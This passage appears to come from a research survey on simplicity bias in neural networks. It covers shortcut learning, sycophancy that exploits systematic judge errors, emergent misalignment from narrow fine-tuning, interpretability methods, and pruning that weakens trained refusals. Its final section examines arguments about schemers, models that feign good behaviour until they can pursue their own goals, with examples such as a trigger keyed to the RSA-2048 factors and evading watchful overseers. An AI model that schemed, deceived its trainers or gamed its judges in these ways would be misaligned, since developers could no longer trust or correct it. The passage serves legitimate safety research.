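Marty and colleagues explain both kinds of result with one calculation. They treat the learner as choosing the rule with the shortest two-part code, so that each rule p has an expected total cost of

L(p) + N × D(p).

Here L(p) is the rule's length in bits, N is the number of training examples and D(p) is the KL divergence, or the average number of excess bits per example. The learner picks the rule with the lowest total, so a longer but more accurate rule 2 overtakes rule 1 at

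N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

In an invented example, three rules distinguish water birds from land birds in photos. The shortcut uses only the background, while the robust rule uses only the bird. The environment-specific rule identifies where the photo was taken, perhaps from the vegetation, and combines the bird with what is usual there. It is the most accurate rule on the training data because it uses all the information, but it may fail in places outside that data.

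| Rule | Bits for the rule | Excess bits per example | Total at 10,000 examples | Total at 100,000 | Total at 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1,000 | 0.2 | **3,000** | 21,000 | 401,000 |
| Robust | 5,000 | 0.05 | 5,500 | **10,000** | 105,000 |
| Environment-specific | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | **50,000** |

The learner switches from the shortcut to the robust rule at 4,000/0.15, or about 26,700 examples, and from the robust rule to the environment-specific rule at 45,000/0.05, or 900,000 examples. Between these two sizes, which Marty and colleagues call the robustness window, it selects the rule that will work elsewhere. A stronger preference for simplicity does harm below the window because it keeps the learner on the shortcut. Above the window, it could keep the learner on the robust rule.

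The window can also be empty. If the environment-specific rule took only 6,000 bits, its total would equal the shortcut's at 25,000 examples, with both at 6,000 bits. The robust rule's total would be 6,250 bits at that size. The robust rule would not have the lowest total at any size, so no amount of data would lead the learner to choose it.

More data of the same kind don't help if the shortcut never fails in training. If every water bird is on water, the background rule has zero excess loss, which stays zero when multiplied by a larger N. The same is true of the data sets in which Shah and colleagues made all the features perfectly predictive. In their version with a less reliable simple feature, the formula implies that an ideal learner would switch to the more reliable feature given enough data.

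Varied data help more. In the invented example, if enough pictures of water birds on land were added to double the shortcut's extra bits to 0.4 per example, the first switch would come earlier, at about 11,400 examples. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining also helps, because a network that already recognises shapes needs fewer extra bits to recognise birds. If pretraining cut the robust rule's length from 5,000 bits to 2,000, the switch would come at about 6,700 examples. But pretraining could also shorten the environment-specific rule, and the learner might then switch away from the robust rule sooner.

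### Testing the calculation on coloured digits

To check the calculation, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether the handwritten digit in a picture was 5 or higher. They coloured each digit red or green and divided the pictures between two environments. Red meant a high digit in one environment and a low digit in the other.

In the first experiment, one environment supplied three-quarters of the pictures, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always did. Relying on colour therefore took about 0.81 more bits per picture than relying on shape, but a network could learn to use colour from very few examples.

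The second experiment made the robust rule less accurate than a more complicated one. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so predictions based on shape alone could be right at most 85% of the time. The two environments were equally common, which made colour useless on its own. But a strip of pixels at the right edge of each picture showed one of 50 random patterns specific to that picture's environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out the environment, then use the colour to get every label right, including the flipped ones.

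The hardest part was estimating L(p), the length of each rule. For each feature, the researchers shuffled all the other features in a copy of the data, so that a network could learn only that one. They then used the prequential code, which measures a rule's length as the total excess loss the network accumulates on new examples before it finishes learning. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. The researchers also counted half-learned versions of each rule, such as recognising a few strokes of a digit, as candidates.

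The networks relied on the features the theory predicted. In the first experiment, they relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In the second, they relied on shape most with an intermediate number of examples, and on the patterns with more. The researchers measured reliance by shuffling one feature in the test pictures and seeing how much accuracy fell. They repeated the comparison with more or less reliable colours, noisier labels and different numbers of patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close to equal. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, probably because a network can use two features at once while each candidate in the theory uses only one.

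The forecasts are less independent of the results than that correlation suggests, because Marty and colleagues measured a rule's length by how quickly a network learns it. In effect, they showed that how quickly a network learns each feature on its own predicts which one it will use when all are available. That is still a real finding, and measuring length this way avoids the arbitrary choice of a programming language, since the network serves as the language. But the method requires listing the features in advance and isolating each one, which the researchers could do because they had put the features in the data themselves. In real photographs and text, features overlap and most are only partly reliable. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because each estimate requires training many networks from scratch.

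Marty and colleagues draw the surprising conclusion that limiting the training data can sometimes make a network more robust. To use this advice, an engineer would need to know roughly what range of dataset sizes has this effect. Testing networks trained on different amounts of data in an environment left out of training would give some indication, but only for environments similar to that one.

### When the judge makes mistakes

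Developers train language models partly on judgements of their answers by people or other models. The developers may want the model to answer truthfully, but a model that gives whatever answer the judge would approve scores at least as well. Truthful answers and approved answers differ only when the judge is wrong.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge is wrong in 5% of cases. If the errors are random, no rule can predict them, so the truthful rule needs no more bits per judgement than any other, however many judgements are collected. If the judge instead always makes the same mistake, such as approving wrong answers that sound confident, a rule that takes this weakness into account predicts every judgement, while the truthful rule needs about 0.29 extra bits per judgement. If describing the weakness takes 2,000 extra bits, the rule that pleases the judge has the lower total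 after about 7,000 judgements, and more feedback from the same judge would only widen the gap.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) conjecture that pretrained models may correct some errors in their feedback because the intended behaviour is the simpler fit. As evidence, they cite Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models avoided some of the weaker models' mistakes. Extra training on unlabelled text related to the task made the strong models better at this. Harris and colleagues take this as a sign that a concept the model already has is simpler for it to learn. But they expect systematic errors to persist. Sycophancy is one example, because agreeing with users whether or not they are right is a simple rule that often earns a reward.

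One proposed remedy, evaluation-conditioned training, adds a description of the judge to each training example. The model can then learn to meet whatever standard is described, instead of learning the judge's weaknesses as part of the task. After training, the developers describe a better judge than any used in training.

Harris and colleagues first tried this on political writing. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, by training it further on a smaller set of articles with a progressive or conservative slant. They trained one version with labels naming each article's slant, a second without labels, and a third with the labels in random order. None of the articles were balanced. They then tested the models by asking for "unbiased" writing on 1,350 new pairs of prompts, each pair taking opposite sides of a topic.

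With correct labels, the model treated the two sides even-handedly in 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled ones. But the original model, given the same instruction and no fine-tuning, scored 82.0%. Training on slanted articles had lowered the score by 32 points, and the labels recovered about half of that. The original model also refused requests more often, in 8.7% of cases compared with 0.5%. Another language model, from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles, did the scoring, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as indicating only the direction of the effect.

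Their second experiment tested sycophancy in arithmetic. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition, and the model had to say whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned the model 1 point, and accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the judge was. If suggestibility was evenly spread, accepting every answer would earn as much on average as checking the sums. A model that didn't know which judge it faced would then have no reason to do the extra work of checking.

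For this experiment they used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. At test time they described a judge who was not suggestible at all, a level the model had never seen in training. The rate of false agreement averaged 21.6% with correct labels, 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. Average accuracy rose from 51.5% without labels to 73.8% with correct ones. The results with correct labels varied between training runs that differed only in their random seeds. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to follow the description of the judge, but in the other three it stayed as sycophantic as the original model. A developer who trained only one model could not have known which result to expect.

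The experiments support the idea that a model can learn a different rule when it is given information about who is judging. They are weaker evidence for the conjecture about simplicity, because Harris and colleagues didn't measure how complex the competing rules were. The method also requires developers to know the judge's weaknesses well enough to describe them. For example, labels that named a judge's political slant would not correct for the judge's tendency to favour confident wrong answers.

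### Broad misalignment after narrow training

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one subject could change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, and it sometimes answered questions unrelated to programming by recommending violence or arguing for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they have since produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and many other kinds of data.

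Two rules fit a training set that consists entirely of bad financial advice: "give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers about money and good answers about everything else". The first is shorter, which may explain why models trained on such data can become harmful on other topics too. Soligo and colleagues (2026) reported that models reach the broad solution much more easily than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. But researchers disagree about the cause, and some question how robust the phenomenon is.

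In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrow solutions that ordinary training might have missed. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice many times, with different schedules for the size of the training steps. A step size that rises and falls can move a network from one solution to another. If training could reach a narrow solution, some run should have learned the bad advice at least as well as another run while behaving better on other subjects.

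To search for such runs, the researchers looked at every pair in which the run with the lower training loss also scored better for behaviour on other subjects, and recorded the largest difference in scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. With only 24 test questions, the largest differences were between 10 and 19 points. They shrank to about 4 points with 200 general questions and to about 2 points or less with 320 questions designed to reveal harmfulness, so the promising runs in the small tests were probably flukes. In general, the better a run had learned the financial advice, the worse it behaved on other subjects.

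This would be expected if the broad solution were the simplest, but other explanations also fit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their runs may have reached the same solution, or different solutions with the same problem. They varied only the step sizes, so nothing in the training rewarded a narrow solution. The search also covered only one model and one data set, using a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

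Another of their results suggests that forgetting plays a part. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a website where readers vote on them. The most unpopular answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most popular ones, to a lesser degree. A general habit of giving harmful answers is unlikely to be the simplest fit to good chemistry advice. It seems more likely that the extra training undid some of the model's earlier safety training.

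The findings about reversing the effect are fragile too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage produced broad misalignment, as in earlier work. Then 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove most of it, and the model resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round caused misalignment again, so the apparent lasting change in the model's character had depended largely on answer length.

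Rao and colleagues also failed to reproduce an earlier study's finding that the direction of the weight updates turned sharply as misalignment set in. In their runs, a similar turn appeared during the first stage, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour, and later stages had many such turns. They don't deny that emergent misalignment exists, but they think it may be less robust than earlier demonstrations suggested.

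The effect is also difficult to measure. Most studies use a few dozen questions or fewer and count the answers that a language model judges to be misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They used 3,202 test items, left out any that matched the subject of the fine-tuning, and trained comparison models on good answers to the same prompts. They combined eight open models with thirteen data sets.

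Fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehave in different ways. If fine-tuning only switched on a general tendency to do harm, we would expect them to misbehave in similar ways. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the widely used set of eight questions. They express each change in behaviour as a fraction of the room a model had left to get worse, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions on average, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18.

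The models also differed greatly in susceptibility, with no clear relationship to size. The average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Neither extreme is easy to interpret. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect general damage. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left part of it untouched. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs.

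These results do not establish that simplicity causes broad misalignment. Domingues and colleagues list several rival explanations, including a harmful persona already present in the model and the intentions that the training data imply. Description length also depends on the learner, so the broad rule may be short for some models and long for others. Unless someone measures those lengths, the simplicity account could explain any pattern of results. A better test, modelled on the coloured-digit experiments, would make the narrow rule easier to learn, for instance by marking every financial question with the same word, and check whether the harmful answers stay within finance.

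## Are simpler models easier to inspect, and what do they lose?

An engineer who could read the rule inside a network would notice a shortcut before it failed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how networks compute their answers, often use simplicity as a guide because they reasonably assume that a simple network gives them less to read. But a short rule can produce behaviour that is hard to predict. For example, a one-line program can take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and then repeat this with each result. Starting from 26, it reaches 1 in 10 steps, but starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Nobody has proved that it reaches 1 from every positive whole number.

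A short program can be harder to predict than a long bus timetable. Anyone can use the timetable to find out when the next bus leaves, because each line makes sense without the others. Description length measures how much there is to read, so a system with a short description can still have parts whose combined behaviour is hard to predict.

### Networks with most of their weights missing

The most direct approach is to simplify the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, each unit connects to many others and often takes part in several unrelated computations. The researchers trained theirs to predict Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the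 network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the parts in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the network depended on them.

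The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information from one place in the text to another, then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the closing mark belongs.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues reasoned from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. The complete network did close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. Correctly predicting an error on unfamiliar inputs is much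 better evidence of understanding than a small circuit is.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense models, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable systems. Interpreting each of three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team had picked tasks that looked simple. They also used the task to work out where to look. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think it would be hard to trace the circuit without data from the task.

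More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

A model can become easier to interpret even as its description length increases. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a model but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became more capable and easier to interpret. Its description became longer because specifying which weights are nonzero takes more bits when there are more possible positions. Ten times as many positions adds about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight.

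### Short explanations of ordinary networks

Other researchers leave the network alone and simplify the explanation. As a language model processes a token (a word or part of one), each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few patterns, or features, from a large dictionary. Many features match recognisable concepts. Developers usually train the autoencoder to use as few features at a time as it can, but Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue for counting bits instead. A message that conveys one list of activations must name each active feature and give its strength, which takes at most about

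L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength and D is the size of the dictionary. The sender also has to transmit the dictionary, but only once.

An existing autoencoder for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, uses about 65 of its 25,000 features for each token. Identifying those features and recording each one's strength with 7 bits takes 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376. Another option is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, although their formula gives about 2,006. Both figures are higher than the autoencoder's, yet minimising only the number of active features would favour the giant dictionary. The comparison is slightly generous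 to the autoencoder, because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations and the alternatives are exact.

We can use the same reasoning to decide whether a combination of features should have its own dictionary entry. Suppose "red" and "square" each apply to 10% of cases. A dictionary could list just those two, or "red only", "square only" and "red square". The longer list always needs fewer active features, since a red square takes one instead of two. If the two properties are independent, describing a case takes 0.94 bits on average with the short list and 0.95 with the longer one, so the short list is better. If red squares make up 8% of all cases, the longer list takes only 0.69 bits, so it is better.

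Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on pictures of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders that reproduced the pictures equally well. The one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Those with more features active learned small fragments, and those with fewer learned something close to whole digits. Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, but the result comes from looking at samples of the features, and digits are much simpler than a language model's activations.

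Even so, they consider more than length, and require that a person can understand each feature separately and add the explanations together. Shorter codes can make this harder. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares ways of describing the activations of DINOv3, an image model from Meta, and finds that dictionaries whose entries are groups of directions need fewer bits than an ordinary sparse autoencoder at every dictionary size tested. The shortest descriptions used groups of two to four directions, so a reader has to interpret a small space of patterns for each group instead of a single pattern.

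### Taking the weights apart

Activations are the results of a computation, and a good description of them may reveal little about how the weights produced them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore split up the weights. They look for a set of components that add up to the original network, only a few of which matter for any one input. Their ideal objective penalises any mismatch between the sum and the original weights, and adds a description length for each input:

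Σ (α × rank + log₂ C),

where the sum runs over the components that the input uses. C is the total number of components, so log₂ C bits identify one of them. A component's rank is roughly the number of separate patterns it reads and writes, and each costs α bits.

With 1,024 components and α = 5, an active component of rank one takes 15 bits to describe. Two of them take 30 bits when both are active, but merging them into one component of rank two reduces this to 20. The merged component also takes 20 bits when only one half is needed, so merging shortens the average description if the two are active together in more than a third of the cases where either is active. That threshold depends on α, which the researcher sets, so the number of "mechanisms" in a network also depends partly on α. At α = 0, everything merges back into the original network, and at very high values, every component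 has rank one.

Braun and colleagues trained with an approximation to this objective, because standard training methods can't minimise it directly. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, with small errors. On a fourth network, which they built by hand, minor changes to the settings produced very different results.

A short description of the network's computation on each input can also explain nothing about the network. One could invent a separate component for each training example that produces the right output, then add a final component to make the total match the original weights. Each example would then need only one component. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) makes this harder by weakening the supposedly unimportant components at random and requiring the output to stay the same. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model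 Parameters*, add an adversary that searches for the combination of weakened components that changes the output most.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The result had about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Many of them respond to coherent categories of input. But when the researchers ran the model with only the components judged important at each position, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Removing the supposedly unimportant components was not always harmless. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the adversary could shift the model's output by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40.2, which is a drastic change. The researchers want more robustness than this,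 though they don't know how much an explanation needs.

They also acknowledge that they are minimising the wrong length. People want a short description of the computation, including how the components interact, and a short list of the weights involved is only a proxy for that. They know of no general way to measure how simple a component's computation is.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, question whether Bushnaq and colleagues' method works on larger models. They gave a language model four examples that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. On one weight matrix from Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, the components found by Bushnaq and colleagues' method also scored 0.20. Cao and colleagues' own method, which ties each component of the weights to a feature of the activations,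 scored 0.62. They ran both methods themselves and tested only one matrix in each model, so better settings for Bushnaq and colleagues' method might narrow the gap. Still, readable components in a four-layer model are weak evidence that the same method will find them in a large one.

### When the stand-in differs from the network

People will use a simplified explanation of a network to predict what the network will do in untested situations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) checked how well this works in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the numbers that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to, keeping only the main directions in which those numbers vary.

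The simplified version, with as few as four directions, made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. A version with eight directions also failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12 in cases that the original got right, so anyone who studied these simplified versions would have underestimated what the network could do.

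Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues forced the model to attend only to the earlier bracket with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so someone inspecting it would have expected the original to handle cases that it got wrong.

They found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code. One attention head seemed to copy names from earlier in the program. After they simplified that head, the model matched the original's correct predictions of repeated names 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% of the time in programming languages it hadn't seen. All these models were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

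Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit did better, because it correctly predicted mistakes that the full network made on unusually long lists. Together, the two results suggest testing an explanation by checking its predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Agreement on familiar inputs would not have revealed which of Friedman and colleagues' simplified models was misleading.

### Using the simple model itself

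Using a simple model from the start removes the gap between a model and its stand-in. Whether this loses much accuracy depends on how many good models there are. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon set" for the models whose loss is within some tolerance of the best model's. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that one can sometimes prove that this set contains a simple model before looking for one.

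A small example shows what such a proof requires. Suppose a hospital scores patients by multiplying each of two measurements by a weight and adding the results, and the score counts as simple if both weights are whole numbers. If we plot each pair of weights as a point on a chart, every point is within about 0.71 of a pair of whole numbers. So if the Rashomon set contains a complete disc with a radius of 0.71, it must contain a simple score. More generally, simple models must be spread closely enough among all the candidates, and the Rashomon set must be wide enough, that the set contains at least one of them. Semenova and colleagues note that many standard algorithms perform about equally well on a vast number of data sets, which is what we would expect if large Rashomon sets were common.

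These conditions don't always hold. A rule with two weights may do well on a table of blood tests, but no such rule applied to individual pixels will recognise a duck. Another difficulty is that the tolerance usually applies to average performance. In the Waterbirds training pictures, about 5% of the birds are on the wrong background, and a model that looks only at the background gets all of those wrong. If the tolerance is 6 percentage points of accuracy, that model can be in the Rashomon set with one that makes no mistakes, and it may well be simpler. If it is simple enough, though, a person might be able to see that it ignores the bird.

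### What compression removes

Companies also simplify models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning sets some of a trained model's weights to zero, usually the smallest, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Average scores often barely change, but the losses can be concentrated in a few cases. Friedman and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hooker and colleagues, who found that pruning image models made them worse at classifying a particular subset of pictures, which people also tended to find harder to classify.

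Compression can change many of a language model's answers with little effect on its average accuracy, because changes in opposite directions offset each other. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after compression. If 60 right answers become wrong and 45 wrong answers become right, accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points, although 105 answers have changed. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) reports that Dutta and colleagues found this pattern under quantization, with between 5% and 13.6% of answers flipping even when accuracy fell by less than 2%. It also describes tests by Hua and colleagues of 50 quantized models on 13 measures of social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, and the responses the model had been most uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

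Pruning can also damage safety training. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 10% or 20% of the weights weakened models' trained refusals. The effect was most severe in small models and varied with how developers had trained them. The paper attributes it to pruning by size, which removes small weights that the safety training relies on. A weight's size is a poor guide to what the weight prevents. Similarly, a punishment state in a repeated game can deter the other player from cheating even if it is never used.

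Pruning can also reduce harmful behaviour if developers choose which weights to remove for that purpose. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) starts with a language model that gave unsafe responses 22.8% of the time and had a usefulness score of 8.07. Removing 3% of the weights uniformly in a single pass made it only modestly safer and cut its usefulness to 2.70. Pruning in repeated rounds, with checks on both safety and usefulness, balanced the two much better. The developers needed examples of the unsafe behaviour to do this, and they won't have examples of a failure that nobody has seen yet.

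## Would a preference for simplicity favour honest models or deceptive ones?

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training so that nobody retrains it before it can pursue a different goal of its own. Developers might never see an example of this failure. A second model could give the same answers because it has the goal its developers intended. The two would get equal scores on every training task, so if training could produce either one, which one it produces depends on inductive bias. Some researchers think a bias towards simplicity would favour the schemer. Others think it would favour the honest model or hardly matter.

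In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) borrows an analogy from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a large business and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, and some only want the results to look good. Others are schemers, who want control of the business for themselves and will do excellent work until they have it.

More training examples can't expose a schemer the way a picture of a water bird on land exposes a rule that relies on the background. A schemer that understands its trainers will give the answer they want to any question they can think of. Unusual tests after training may not help either, because some inputs are easier to recognise than to produce. Hubinger cites Paul Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has found. A model could behave well until somebody shows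 it the factors, which it could check with one multiplication. Its developers couldn't test for this because they don't know the factors.

### Why the schemer might be the shorter program

Hubinger argues that the schemer may well be simpler, by which he means that less code would be needed to write down the algorithm in its weights. He pictures a capable model as a world model, which represents how things work, a search procedure, which finds actions that achieve a goal, and the goal itself. The total is then

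length(model) = length(world model) + length(search procedure) + length(goal).

Both models have to understand the world and plan well, or they wouldn't score well in training. Hubinger therefore treats the first two lengths as equal and compares only the goals. (He doesn't claim that real networks divide up so neatly.)

An honest model's goal could specify the intended behaviour in full, or it could be a pointer, an instruction to do what the developers want as represented in a certain part of its world model. A schemer can have any goal that reaches far enough into the future, such as maximising the number of gold coins it gets over all time. It reasons that it must please its trainers now to get coins later, and it uses its world model to work out how. Hubinger names these three kinds of model after Christ (who shares God's values), Martin Luther (who looks them up in the Bible) and Blaise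 Pascal (who obeys for fear of the consequences).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intended behaviour takes 20,000 bits to describe, a reliable pointer to it takes 500, and the schemer's goal of getting coins takes 50. Under a simplicity prior, the schemer is then favoured over the model with the pointer by 2^450 to 1. If the developers ask for more complicated behaviour, the description of that behaviour gets longer but the description of the schemer's goal doesn't, so Hubinger expects schemers to win once the training objective is complicated enough.

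### The schemer also has to know what its trainers want

Robert Kirk, in a comment on Hubinger's talk, objects that the schemer's total should also include a full specification of the training objective in its world model and a pointer to that specification, because its search procedure needs both to plan for a good score. If the honest model's world model lacks these, the schemer's world model is longer. If both have them, the honest model can use the same pointer as its goal. In the example, the schemer would need the 500-bit pointer in addition to its 50 bits for the coins, making it 50 bits longer than the honest model instead of 450 bits shorter.

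Hubinger's closest answer came during the talk, when a listener suggested that the schemer must be the more complex model. Hubinger distinguished a network's weights from its activations, which it computes afresh for every input. A schemer has to work out what its trainers want each time it runs, which takes computing time. But the conclusion needs to exist only in the activations, not in the weights, so it doesn't make the code longer.

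This deals with only part of Kirk's objection. If a world model can work out from the situation what the trainers want, it can do so for an honest model too, whose goal could be to act on the result. Hubinger thinks it is hard to make a goal point at the right thing. In his example, a model that should care about its mother instead cares about the first thing it sees, and it continues to do so after learning that the two are different. A schemer that learned of such a difference would correct its behaviour at once, because its score depends on doing so. The disagreement is therefore about how many more bits it takes to point at the right thing than at an arbitrary long-term goal.

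### How much a simpler goal could save

In *Simplicity arguments*, part of a long report on scheming, Carlsmith tries to put an upper limit on that difference. He mostly counts a network's parameters (its weights) instead of lines of code, because the length of the code depends on the programming language. A model like GPT-4 has on the order of a trillion parameters. If 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model knows 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would therefore save at most a millionth of the model's parameters.

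Even that estimate is too high, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty to fake it. The real difference is in how much complexity it adds to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take longer to learn, but it isn't obviously harder to pursue for someone who understands both.

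Pointers could still differ in length. If a model kept its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first, concepts near the top would have shorter pointers, and a schemer could have any suitable goal from the first hundred. But even with 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, no pointer needs more than 50 bits. Carlsmith estimates that, at one parameter per bit, a shorter pointer would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

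Whether 50 bits are negligible depends on how training favours shorter goals. If a shorter goal helps only by freeing parameters for other work, 50 bits in a trillion hardly matter. But under a simplicity prior, a goal that is 50 bits shorter is favoured by about 10^15 to 1, however large the rest of the model is. The small networks with random weights had a bias of roughly that strength, but they computed functions of seven input bits, which are very different from the goals of a language model. Belrose, a machine learning researcher, doubts that the simplicity bias of neural networks is related to Kolmogorov complexity.

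A preference this strong could also count against the schemer. If scheming needs 51 bits of extra machinery in the weights, for example to judge when to stop cooperating, the schemer loses its advantage. Hubinger assumes in his calculation that it needs none, but Carlsmith finds it plausible that a schemer's extra reasoning would take extra parameters.

Carlsmith also draws an odd prediction from the simplicity argument. If training selected goals purely for simplicity, every schemer would have the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever its training was about. A model trained to collect gold coins could end up wanting to maximise hydrogen. He is sceptical of this, and in most stories about scheming, the model's goal has some connection to its training. Goals that matter in training might add less complexity to the model, but then the intended goal would too.

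The argument also works only if the training objective is complicated. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger and others have described minimising next-token prediction error as about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is partly why Hubinger is less worried about models that have only learned to predict text.

### The price of extra reasoning

A schemer has to conclude that good behaviour serves its goal, and then keep checking whether to stop cooperating. Carlsmith compares the second task to planning a coup in a state where the police watch everyone, stage false opportunities and control much of the news. If the schemer also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to hide the evidence and keep its lies consistent.

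Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a deceptive model would need just to decide to cooperate. Take a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the decision takes at least ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. If a simpler goal saves a millionth of the parameters, that is 0.0001%. Carlsmith therefore thinks the extra reasoning probably outweighs the saving from a simpler goal, though he calls the calculation hazy. A network can do some of its reasoning in parallel with other work, and he has no exchange rate between parameters and steps.

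A model with a memory could decide once to cooperate and then look up that decision, but the stored decision would take up space much as a goal does. Once "do well in training" is in the weights and produces good behaviour, the original goal is no longer useful in training. Carlsmith suggests that training might then remove it, much as Rubinstein's players discard a punishment state they never enter. The resulting model would try to do well in training and would no longer be a schemer, but it might still tell an easily fooled judge what the judge wants to hear.

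Hubinger agrees that schemers lose on speed. A developer could exploit this by adding a penalty on running time, so that the learner minimises

loss + λ × length + μ × steps.

If the schemer saves 50 bits but needs ten extra steps, it loses whenever μ is more than five times λ.

Hubinger doubts that developers could apply such a penalty without hurting performance too much. Hubinger argues that larger models do better partly because they can use more computation on each answer, which allows simpler methods that take longer to run, like the short program for the digits of π. As evidence, Hubinger cites double descent in translation networks. The smallest networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly had the worst test results of any size.

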